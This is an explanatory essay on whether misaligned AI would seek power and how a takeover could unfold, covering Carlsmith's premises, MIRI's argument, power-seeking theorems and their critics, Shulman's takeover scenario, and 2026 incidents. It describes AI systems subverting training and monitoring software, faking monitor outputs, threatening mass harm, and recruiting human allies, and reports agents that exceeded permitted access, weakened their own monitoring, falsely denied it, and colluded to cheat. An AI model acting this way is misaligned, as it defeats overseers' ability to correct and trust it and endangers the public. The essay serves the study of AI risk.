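# Would misaligned AI try to seize power, and how likely is a takeover?

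## What an AI takeover is and what the argument for it must show

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems that do not share human values hold decisive power and people can no longer stop them. Some researchers think that AI companies are on course to bring one about, perhaps within a few years. Others think a takeover is very unlikely, or that the argument for expecting one fails at a particular step. The claim that AI will take over has several parts, and a person can accept some and reject others. Developers would have to build AI capable enough to take control, the AI would need goals that they did not intend, those goals would have to give it a reason to seek power, and the attempt would have to succeed.

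The views of six people cover much of the range of opinion on AI takeover. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone if developers built it with anything like present methods. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of chatbots on human ratings and now heads the Alignment Research Center, long expected a slower and safer transition but has lately become far more alarmed. Carl Shulman, a researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has worked out in detail how AI systems could take control. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, has argued against expecting a sudden leap in AI abilities. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded the research group Epoch AI before Mechanize, shares much of that scepticism. Matthew Barnett, another co-founder of Mechanize,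 has argued that AIs with goals of their own would usually do better by trading with people than by fighting them.

### The basic terms

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not endorse. The definition concerns what a system is trying to do, regardless of how well it does it. Paul Christiano similarly said in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan that an aligned system is trying to do what people want it to do. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) gives the example of an AI that trades shares for its owner. If it buys a share that then falls, it has made a mistake, but it is not misaligned as long as it was trying to make money. A misaligned system is more like an employee who steals from the company than one who gives a bad presentation. Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way to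 distinguish faults in a system's goals from other faults, and he expects unclear cases.

A modern AI can have goals its developers did not intend, because they do not program its goals directly. They train a neural network by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters step by step to improve its score. The score depends on behaviour, and different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training.

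Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work, whatever its goals. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano said people would have little chance of controlling systems "much better than humans at almost everything". Many who worry about takeover expect such systems to come out of an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid AI progress driven by AIs that do AI research. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) describes a loop in which better algorithms yield more and better automated researchers, who find better algorithms. He calls the evidence about it very uncertain.

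A takeover does not strictly require superintelligence. Christiano asked Filan to imagine 10 billion people living alongside 100 billion AI systems of roughly human ability, which do almost all the thinking and, unless people have been very careful, run most of the armies. Each AI might be no worse than a bad employee. But by the time people decided to dismiss them, the AIs might already control the systems people would need to do it.

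Christiano defined takeover on 9 November 2026 in the first of that year's Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures 2026*). According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he described a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" as humans now do on Earth, and in which anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. By this definition, a president whose orders no longer have any effect has lost control, even if they still legally hold office.

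An AI that breaks into a company's network or ruins a bank has done harm, but it has not taken over, because people can still shut it down. Carlsmith discusses a less clear case, in which an AI has made so many copies of itself that people would have to switch off the internet to remove them, and they settle for sharing power with it. People keep some power in this case, but he doubts that the arrangement would last, since an AI that has already taken power against people's wishes would have reason to take more.

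### Takeover, extinction and other bad futures

An AI takeover might or might not lead to extinction, the death of all humans. Wells quotes Christiano as thinking it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if they could not keep their environment habitable. Even if everyone lived, he said, a takeover would end human self-determination. Press reports can blur this distinction. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) has "extinction" in its headline, but it quoted Christiano as warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and saying "Most people could die", which falls short of extinction. Anyone comparing published probabilities has to check which event each one is for. A person's probability of takeover can never be lower than their probability that AI takes over and kills everyone,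 and it may be much higher.

AI could also wreck the future without a takeover. A dictator might use perfectly obedient AI to crush all opposition, but a human would then hold the power. Carlsmith leaves such cases out of his estimate, along with disasters in which misaligned AI never seeks power. Christiano raised two other possibilities with Filan. AI may speed up history so much that a nuclear war that might have been centuries away happens within a few years. People may also hand over so much of their thinking to AI that their values drift into ones they would once have rejected, and nobody outside the process would be left to notice.

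Not every transfer of power to AI counts as a takeover. Carlsmith thinks sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be the right path for humanity, but he objects to systems that force it on people who never chose it.

### Gradual and sudden loss of control

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two takeover stories that both begin in a world where people already use AI for nearly everything. They are alternatives to the familiar picture, in which one malicious machine surprises its makers and quickly overpowers the world.

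The gradual story starts from the fact that trial and error works only for goals whose results can be measured. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but no such experiment can show whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. AI makes measurable goals much easier to pursue, and progress on other goals falls behind. People therefore give their AI systems proxies, such as profit for value to customers or reported crime for actual crime. Under enough pressure to improve the proxies, they stop being good measures of the original goals. Companies then raise profits by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, and police forces lower the number of complaints by suppressing them.

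For a while people notice and patch the proxies. Eventually the patching becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so they leave that to trial and error too, with its own measurable target. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile people do get richer, and well-informed observers disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". No system ever seizes power, and there may be no date on which control passed. That makes the gradual story hard to test, because two people could live through the same decade and firmly disagree about whether humanity was losing control or prospering, with no event to prove either of them wrong.

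In the sudden story, some systems seek power, which means acting to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom from correction beyond what a task permits. Training tries out a vast number of possible ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. Once systems understand the world well enough, one that seeks influence will score well too, because doing well in training is a good route to influence. Christiano is worried because a wide variety of goals would lead a system to seek influence (the thesis of instrumental convergence), whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. He takes some comfort from the fact that training changes systems gradually, so it might produce one with roughly good intentions before any is capable enough to benefit from scheming. In 2019 he did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers, though he found it very plausible that it would by default.

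At first the influence-seekers are useful and look harmless. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Some systems misbehave openly, such as an automated company that runs off with its investors' money. People fix these small failures, and if they do this well, they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them of worse. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. From then on, the influence-seekers no longer benefit from behaving well. A war or a serious cyberattack makes a few systems fail, which worsens the crisis and causes more failures. When it is over, the influence-seekers remain and nobody can remove them. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang". He also describes a bloodless version, in which generals find that their order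 has been ignored and that they can enforce it only through the same machines.

The two stories can be stages of one process, since gradual reliance on AI creates the conditions for sudden collapse. Which one people would see depends partly on how hard they resist and how fast AI improves. Christiano told Filan that he mostly expected drift, with humanity like a rich man whose subordinates never quite carry out his instructions. Violence becomes more likely if people try to switch the machines off. In 2019 he noted that if AI improved fast enough, there would be no long period of wide deployment, and the same problems would arise inside a single laboratory. By November 2026 he was focused on this faster version. Patel reports him arguing that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be beyond human control.

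### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith released his report in April 2021, while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. He broke the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises about AI systems with three properties. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or political strategy; they make and carry out plans; and they understand how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. They need not be superintelligent, because they could have all three properties and still be worse than people at many other tasks.

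Each number below is a conditional probability, the chance that a premise is true given that every premise above it in the table is true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability in 2021 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than ones that do not avoid it but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
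| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure, 65%, is his own forecast of AI progress, which the report does not defend. He is confident in the incentives because planning is so useful for work such as running a company or a research programme. He is not certain, because collections of narrow tools might do the same work without being an agent.

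The premise about difficulty is that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that somebody would still want to use, not that they are impossible to build. A safe system has to behave well in the situations it will really meet, not in every physically possible one. Carlsmith thought that ordinary testing would expose many bad systems before release. But a system might get through by pretending to be safe, or a company under competitive pressure might release it knowing the risk. To pretend, an AI would need to understand its situation. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which rearranges Carlsmith's premises, lists separately the claim that some systems will know that they are AIs and whether they are in training or in use.

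A trillion dollars of damage is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith went no higher than 65% because he expected smaller accidents to come first and provoke some response. He gave the next step only 40% because a trillion-dollar disaster is still very far from the end of human control.

Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Someone could accept the rest of the argument and still reject this last premise because they expect very intelligent machines to come to see what is right and build a good world. Carlsmith is not persuaded. He argues that if people program an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will not lead it to see that winning is right. He also says he had not thought very much about this premise.

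Most of the room for disagreement lies in the two 40% figures. Doubling both would quadruple the total, to about 21%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his own total to more than 10%, but the note announcing the change gave no new figures for the separate premises. Treating the first two premises as certain and leaving the other four unchanged would be enough to raise the total to 9.9%. He had warned from the start that the numbers were unstable. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% with his mood, and his most pessimistic inputs gave about 40%.

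### Does multiplying make the risk look too small?

Multiplying the six probabilities is correct if each is conditional on the earlier premises, but people are bad at supposing that those premises have come true. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, companies have released dangerous systems despite earlier warnings, and such a world will probably handle the next stage badly too. Someone who pictures today's institutions at each step will therefore set the later probabilities too low. The corrections need not be large to matter. Raising the trillion-dollar premise from 65% to 80% and the disempowerment premise from 40% to 60% nearly doubles the total, from 5.1% to 9.5%.

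Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Part of the error is that people are reluctant to call any step nearly certain. If they cautiously give each of six steps a 90% chance, the total comes to only 53%, so splitting an argument into more steps can lower the answer even if the facts haven't changed.

The premises also leave out some routes to the same outcome. Somebody might build dangerous systems out of curiosity or release them by accident, and a system lacking one of the three properties might seek power anyway. Much of Christiano's gradual story arguably falls outside the premises too, since its systems pursue profit or approval ratings and need not seek power. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to the framing, and compares its objection to one from Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, who finds it more natural to see the danger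 as a set of alternative routes. The review would start from the goal of reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Under that framing, safety requires many conditions to hold, and multiplying their probabilities makes it look improbable.

Carlsmith accepts much of this. He calls the product of his premises' probabilities a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for the missing routes. But he points out that people can hide steps in a short argument as easily as they can add unnecessary ones to a long one, and that some events do depend on many things happening. As a check, he rewrote the case with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence because, as he says, he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. His better defence is that the premises cover most of his uncertainty, so he would worry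 much less if he learned that one was false.

The table does constrain high estimates. A product of probabilities cannot exceed the smallest of them, so anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% must either give every premise at least 90% or expect most of the danger to come from routes that Carlsmith left out.

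## Whether misaligned AI would want power

The best-known argument that misaligned AI would seek power comes from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The argument is that very capable AI will pursue goals, that training will not give it the goals its developers intended, and that power helps with almost any goal it might have instead. *The Problem*, a MIRI essay from early 2025, gives the short version. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case at length that year in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith's premises about difficulty and power-seeking depend on similar reasoning.

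### MIRI's argument

MIRI calls an AI goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it has feelings or desires. The chess program Stockfish does this on a chessboard, changing its plan whenever the opponent interferes but always playing to win. MIRI thinks an AI would need the same persistence to run a large engineering project, because plans in the real world keep going wrong. Companies want AI that can do such work, so they will build AI that pursues goals.

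MIRI distinguishes choosing a goal that a very capable AI could safely pursue from getting any chosen goal into the AI at all. It considers the second problem more fundamental, since training scores only behaviour. Its main analogy is evolution, which selected only for passing on genes but did not produce people who care about that above all else. Evolution gave people a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until they invented junk food. MIRI expects AI to acquire similar proxies, which match the intended goal during training but diverge from it once the AI has more options. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in a passage quoted in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They call a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict" and very unlikely to match human ones, however its developers trained it.

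A goal-oriented AI would have a reason to seek power, because it cannot pursue its goal if people switch it off or retrain it to want something else. MIRI argues that such an AI would treat shutdown and correction like any other obstacle. Resources would also help it, whatever its goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page in the book's online supplement, adds that the AI would prefer plans that are likely to succeed, and therefore plans that leave few decisions to anyone else. People would be in its way, even if it did not hate them, because they use resources and could build a rival AI.

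MIRI also thinks that developers would have to get alignment right on the first try. Engineers usually learn from failures, but an AI too weak to take over may behave well only because it has no better option. MIRI compares testing such a system to judging whether someone would abuse real power by watching them play a board game when they know they have an audience. Testing becomes informative once an AI is strong enough to take over, but a failure at that point could be fatal.

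### Instrumental convergence and the theorems

Bostrom (2012) gave the standard version of the instrumental convergence thesis, which applies to any intermediate goal that helps achieve a wide range of final goals. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, the thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Carlsmith illustrates this with an AI programmed to lose at chess.

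A small example shows how the convergence works. Suppose an AI can either switch itself off or enter a room with three places, where it can stay for good in whichever one it values most. That makes four possible outcomes, including being off. If we know nothing about the AI's goal, we should treat each outcome as equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a three in four chance that it has a reason to stay on, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

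Alex Turner and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into theorems in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021). Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out their model before criticising it. An agent moves through a finite set of states, each with a fixed reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Turner and colleagues define the agent's power in a state *s* as:

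Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V\* is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from *s* onwards if it acted perfectly. R(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, is subtracted because power is about the future. E averages over the different reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. So an agent has a lot of power if it is in a good position to achieve whatever it turns out to want.

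"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that if the futures open from one state include a copy of the futures open from another, the first state gives at least as much power under most reward functions. It also proves that actions which keep more options open tend to be optimal, provided the agent cannot reach the same states by some other action. "Most" here means that if the rewards in any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. Shutdown is usually not optimal, because an agent that is shut down stays shut down and has no other options.

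The theorems assume an optimal agent whose rewards depend on states, and they do not model training. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that far-sighted agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

### Power as useful, sought, or sought at any cost

The argument for a takeover requires that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. This is easy to confuse with two weaker claims, that power would help with many goals and that many agents would therefore seek it.

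Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts the first claim and derives a version of the second. He considers an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected value by its own goal. The goal is random, meaning that no outcome is favoured in advance, no goal is ruled out, and the agent prefers some outcomes to others. If one option lets the agent do everything a second option does and more, it is more likely to choose the first. If the first option also widens what the agent can bring about in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept some risk to do so. Survival usually meets this stricter condition, at least in an idealised model, because an agent that survives can still choose to do nothing.

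Tarsney acknowledges that real choices rarely look like this, since most open some possibilities and close others. He tries a looser definition, which compares how wide two sets of options are even if neither contains the other. With this definition, he can prove only that the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful option, which allows for a tie, and many pairs of options have no ranking. He thinks the results predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. This makes sense, because an agent in control of everything could bring about nearly any outcome that its alternatives offered. But he does not defend the third claim, and he is unsure how much weight the argument deserves, since training might reliably remove power-seeking.

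Thorstad grants that power is useful but denies that this determines what agents will do. He says money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He accepts that AI might seek some power, as most people do, but rejects the inference to the third claim. Very few people want permanent control over humanity, and he finds no good argument that AI systems would.

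Thorstad also doubts that shuffling rewards reveals much about real agents. Suppose a man would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two acts would make him prefer robbery, but given how he learned his values, he was never likely to end up that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do to her greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour crime, without making him any more dangerous. Thorstad then replaces the "off" state in Turner's model with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. The same theorem now implies that most shuffles favour entering that network. Either developers can easily prevent power-seeking by adding such states, or counting states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. The second seems much more plausible to me, and Thorstad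 has sympathy for it.

Tarsney and Thorstad disagree less than they first appear to. Tarsney uses random goals to represent complete ignorance about what an AI wants, while Thorstad argues that people are not completely ignorant, because developers choose the training. The case for power-seeking therefore depends heavily on MIRI's claim about what training produces.

Thorstad's own evidence on that is thin. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible reasons, but MIRI never doubted that an AI could pass an ethics test, and passing one doesn't guarantee ethical behaviour. In September 2026, Anthropic described a case in which its model Claude Fable 5 rationalised fixing prices in a simulated business, although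 it had earlier called this unethical.

### Do developers get what they train for?

Barnett and colleagues dispute MIRI's claim about training. They say Yudkowsky and Soares use parables instead of evidence, and they think the comparison with evolution fails. Evolution could adjust only the genome, which holds far less information than the brain and nothing that a person learns in life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network that acts. They think human learning is a closer parallel. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

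MIRI had already conceded that gradient descent is "much less random than natural selection". It replies that the two are still alike in the way that matters, because both find simple solutions that work well enough and then build on them. Adjusting every parameter does not give developers control over goals if the score depends only on behaviour. The child in the example also starts with a human brain, which readily absorbs the norms of the people around it. Even so, the objection seriously weakens the argument from evolution, which is a single case and worked by a cruder mechanism. Evolution supports the claim that training can produce unintended goals, but it cannot show that training will almost never produce good ones.

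The two sides also disagree about what misbehaviour by today's AI systems means. Yudkowsky and Soares list examples that they think reveal alien drives, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks, and extreme flattery of users. Barnett and colleagues point out that people do all of these things, so the list fits "human drives" better. They add that the behaviour is rare. The best reply to the first point is that an AI trained to imitate human writing would misbehave in human ways whatever its goals were. Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence" for this reason. Human drives are also not very reassuring, since people who have them have seized power in many countries.

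Barnett and colleagues respond that by this logic a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. The comparison is not quite fair, because the colleague, unlike an AI, was not trained repeatedly until they looked generous. But the underlying complaint is a good one, because no observation of current AI could count as evidence against a theory that treats bad behaviour as confirmation and disregards friendly behaviour.

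Lastly, Barnett and colleagues argue that developers can make AI safer by trial and error, as engineers did with cars and planes. OpenAI's models became much more compliant between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between an AI too weak to resist and one that can kill everyone. Microsoft, for example, is in between, because nobody could easily shut it down but it could not take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through the same range. More recent evidence partly supports them. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had built tests from failures it had seen in real use, and that models which improved on those tests behaved more safely in practice. In September it reported that its new model GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation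 of more than 54,000 coding tasks. It also warned that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, which limits what such results show.

MIRI's defenders answer by comparing AI to a dragon raised by a city that it will eventually be strong enough to burn down. However slowly the dragon grows, its keepers must at some point trust that what worked when it was small will work when it is large. In a debate about *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong, one participant imagined two dozen differences between the safe period and the dangerous one. If developers see early signs of twelve and foresee another six, they will still miss six. A critic replied that a difference between the test and the real thing proves little by itself, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The critic thought the frightening case was an AI already working against its developers, because they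 would see good behaviour until it could win.

People often conflate the claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try with the claim that developers can learn nothing from earlier failures. Christiano, as quoted by another participant, accepts the first claim and rejects the second. That seems right, but it doesn't settle the matter, because trial and error helps a lot against faults that show up early and much less against an AI that hides its goals.

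### What the 2026 incidents show about motive

Two sets of incidents in 2026 provide better evidence than the earlier examples because they happened outside invented dilemmas. Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, saying it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed.

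The new assessment attributes the models' behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. Claude Mythos 5, the worst case, kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs of reality, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission. It went ahead much less often when given added hints that it lacked permission. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised it was attacking something real, but it continued in most reruns.

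Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents, and no attempts to hide evidence or work with other agents. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the October incidents involved two OpenAI agents that, while doing routine coding work, treated ordinary instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitor for misbehaviour. One then falsely denied this to its user. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the company had also seen several agents launch new work with monitoring turned off.

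Exceeding a task's limits in this way counts as power-seeking even if the AI does it only to finish the task, but it is different from wanting power for its own ends. An agent that only wants to finish the task has no use for the access afterward, and a clear enough prohibition may stop it, while an agent with its own ends would have reason to keep the access and hide it. Nearly everything in Anthropic's account suggests that the AI was only trying to finish its task. The OpenAI cases are harder to interpret because the false denial could have been an attempt to hide what the agent had done or just a mistake about its own work.

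These incidents require little change to the views of either MIRI or Barnett and colleagues. They fit MIRI's warning that the persistence that makes AI useful also makes it treat limits as obstacles. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz draws a similar lesson from an earlier model, which OpenAI had trained to work for long periods without giving up and which carried that persistence too far. Barnett and colleagues had named cheating on tasks as one of the most plausible future risks because it had already happened, and they expected developers to fix such faults as they appeared. Anthropic's figures give that expectation some support. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1.

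The history of that improvement is less comforting. Anthropic left some training exercises meant to teach models to respect boundaries out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because employees found the version without them more usable. It now calls this a mistake. In another experiment, it trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in its tasks, and that version carried out a simulated attack on another company in 38% of runs. None of the eight ordinary models did. So training does shape motives, as Barnett and colleagues say, but flawed tasks can teach unintended lessons that affect behavior well beyond those tasks.

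The incidents support the modest claim that capable agents will take forbidden access when it helps them, and they weaken Thorstad's suggestion that moral understanding will keep agents from doing so. They give little direct support to the claim that AI would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Evidence that agents tend to escape oversight even when the task gives them no reason to would support that claim more directly. OpenAI has not ruled out such a tendency. Zorz reports that OpenAI plans to compare paired tests, rerun agents from the same point and examine their internal activity to see whether the agents misunderstood why monitoring matters or have "a propensity to evade misalignment monitoring in particular".

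## How a takeover could unfold, and whether trade would pay better

An AI that wanted power would still need a way to get it. In June 2023, Carl Shulman gave one of the most detailed public accounts of how that might happen in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Yudkowsky had argued on the same podcast that any plan people can describe will be worse than what a superintelligence would do. Shulman replied that if an event is likely, it shouldn't be very hard to sketch some rough ways it could happen. He mostly avoided speculative technology such as nanotechnology, because many people doubt that it would work.

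### Control of the servers

Shulman imagines many AI systems, all of which would take over if they saw a good opportunity. Some safety plans rely on one AI to police another, and he thinks those plans fail if both would rather join forces.

He argues that people would lose control long before they saw any violence. If developers still controlled an AI's training, they would correct it as soon as it openly attacked people, so that control must already have failed by the time AIs can attack openly. The controls are all software, including the program that adjusts an AI's parameters, the monitors that watch its behaviour and any tools for reading its internal activity. AI systems might hack the computers that run this software, or leave weaknesses in them when developers use AI to design the next generation. Patel compared this to a 1984 demonstration by Ken Thompson, a creator of the operating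 system Unix, that a doctored programming tool could plant a secret login in the software it built.

After that, the AIs would control what the monitoring shows. Developers would see good results and believe they had solved alignment, which Shulman compares to a Potemkin village. The AIs would not need to escape. There are few giant data centres and they are easy to find, so it may be safer for the AIs to stay where they are and let people keep supplying them with chips and power.

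### Waiting, or moving early

If the AIs can wait, people build most of what they need to take over. Rival powers build automated factories and then automated armies, because each fears being helpless against the others. A country with a lead of a year or two could decide that robot armies are too dangerous, but Shulman expects such restraint to weaken as its rivals catch up. Once armies are automated, the takeover might consist of an army ignoring an order, much like the bloodless ending in Christiano's 2019 story. Even a country that built no robot army would have an industrial base run by AI.

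Some AIs might not want to wait, because their developers could replace them with newer systems that have different goals, or could discover what they had done. At this stage they would have great intelligence but few machines, so Shulman expects them to rely on methods that mostly need knowledge. They could steal money and hire people who don't know who is paying them. They could also threaten mass death with biological weapons, which would put them in roughly the position of a nuclear power. A government that was ready to bomb the data centres would have to reconsider. Patel objected that governments should accept even terrible losses rather than lose power permanently. Shulman answered that leaders would be choosing between certain death now and a promise of good treatment that might be true.

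The AIs could also offer technology to a state that had fallen behind in AI, and it might give them land and workers in order to catch up. Patel hoped that no government would be so foolish, but each would know that another might accept the deal if it refused. Shulman compares this to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire. The conquistadors were far too few to win alone, and most of the soldiers who overthrew the Aztecs were local people who resented Aztec rule. The Spanish gradually subjugated those allies too. AIs might need fewer allies than the Spanish did, since better targeting and intelligence can make a small force much stronger.

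Patel pointed out that the Taliban and the Vietcong had beaten a far more advanced army. Shulman replied that American forces could destroy any fixed position in those wars but couldn't suppress an insurgency within their legal and ethical limits. He thinks AI would be very good at suppressing one, because it could watch everyone through existing cameras and microphones. Industry would be the weakest part of an early takeover. AIs that revealed themselves before they could make their own chips would depend on large, vulnerable data centres and global supply chains, so Shulman expects them to stay hidden if they can.

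### Why the AIs' position is also hard

Shulman nevertheless called the position of AIs plotting a takeover "astonishingly difficult". As long as people control the servers, gradient descent pushes the AIs to do well on anything people can evaluate. Developers could ask them for plans to suppress a robot rebellion and reward the plans that looked best. They could also have an AI design experiments to make a copy of itself misbehave, for example by altering the copy's internal activity so that it believed nobody was testing it. Training would reward AIs that found convincing evidence of a plot, reshaping their minds to make them better informers, which no government has been able to do to human conspirators.

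This gives people a second chance even if early AIs are misaligned. People might be able to use AIs they don't trust to do enough safety research to fix the problem before those AIs can take the servers. Shulman doesn't think this is safe, since the work would have to happen very quickly during an intelligence explosion. His optimism and his pessimism both depend on who controls the training software, because that software creates the pressure to inform on a conspiracy, and the pressure ends when the AIs control it.

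### Christiano's scenario and the evidence from 2026

Christiano's scenario of November 2026 follows a similar order but moves much faster. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it begins with AI companies automating their own research, which Christiano considers the main near-term danger. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes how a swarm of agents then gains effective control of the company that built it and copies itself outside it. Billions of copies take control of the infrastructure that runs on the internet and later overthrow the US government. Christiano thinks this could plausibly happen within six to twelve months, though he stresses that the timing is very uncertain.

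He also expects the AIs to use people. In his Hinton Lectures, he said an AI resisting a government could recruit human allies and play groups with conflicting goals against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Members of the public might not be able to tell whether the AI was at fault, or whether a government or technology company was abusing it. In Shulman's scenario, the AIs win allies with threats and bargains, but confusion might be enough to delay a government's response.

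The best recent evidence on the first step comes from a test that the UK's AI Security Institute describes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute built a simulated company network with stronger security than its earlier ones and did not plant a way in. Both OpenAI models broke through it without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network only in April. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

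So AI can now break into fairly well protected computers, as Shulman's first step requires. The test provides much less evidence about whether it could do so unnoticed, because no security team was watching. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models a head start, and the models were doing what the testers asked. The October incidents, in which OpenAI agents weakened their own monitoring, are closer to Shulman's scenario because those agents were already inside the company.

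There is some evidence on whether AIs would act together. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes swarms of agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The agents chose leaders and coordinated to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access. But they all came from one company, so the episode doesn't show whether AIs built by rival companies would join forces.

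Neither the cyber test nor the swarms show that AIs could go from controlling computers to using physical force. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) thinks that step is far harder than Shulman and others suggest. He once commanded a US Army company with about $400 million of helicopters, drones and other equipment, and he says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it even if they controlled the whole internet and the power grid. People operate most military equipment, and it is generally offline. Armies also change slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019.

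Steckler's objection is stronger against Christiano's scenario than against the patient version of Shulman's, since nobody could rebuild an army around AI in a year. In Shulman's version, AI speeds up industry first, so the past pace of military procurement may be a poor guide. Steckler also thinks a takeover is improbable because many unlikely events would have to happen together. But he lists three approaches: seizing existing weapons, building new ones, and persuading or threatening armies into standing down. Ruling out a takeover requires blocking all three, and the last doesn't depend on controlling any military hardware.

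### The case for trade

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu accept much of this about what AI could do, but dispute that AIs would have a good reason to do it. In April 2025 they told Patel that AIs would develop within the human economy. Besiroglu compared speaking of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", when changes in farming, transport, law and finance mattered as well as engines. On this view, AIs would become powerful by working for people and doing business with them under existing laws.

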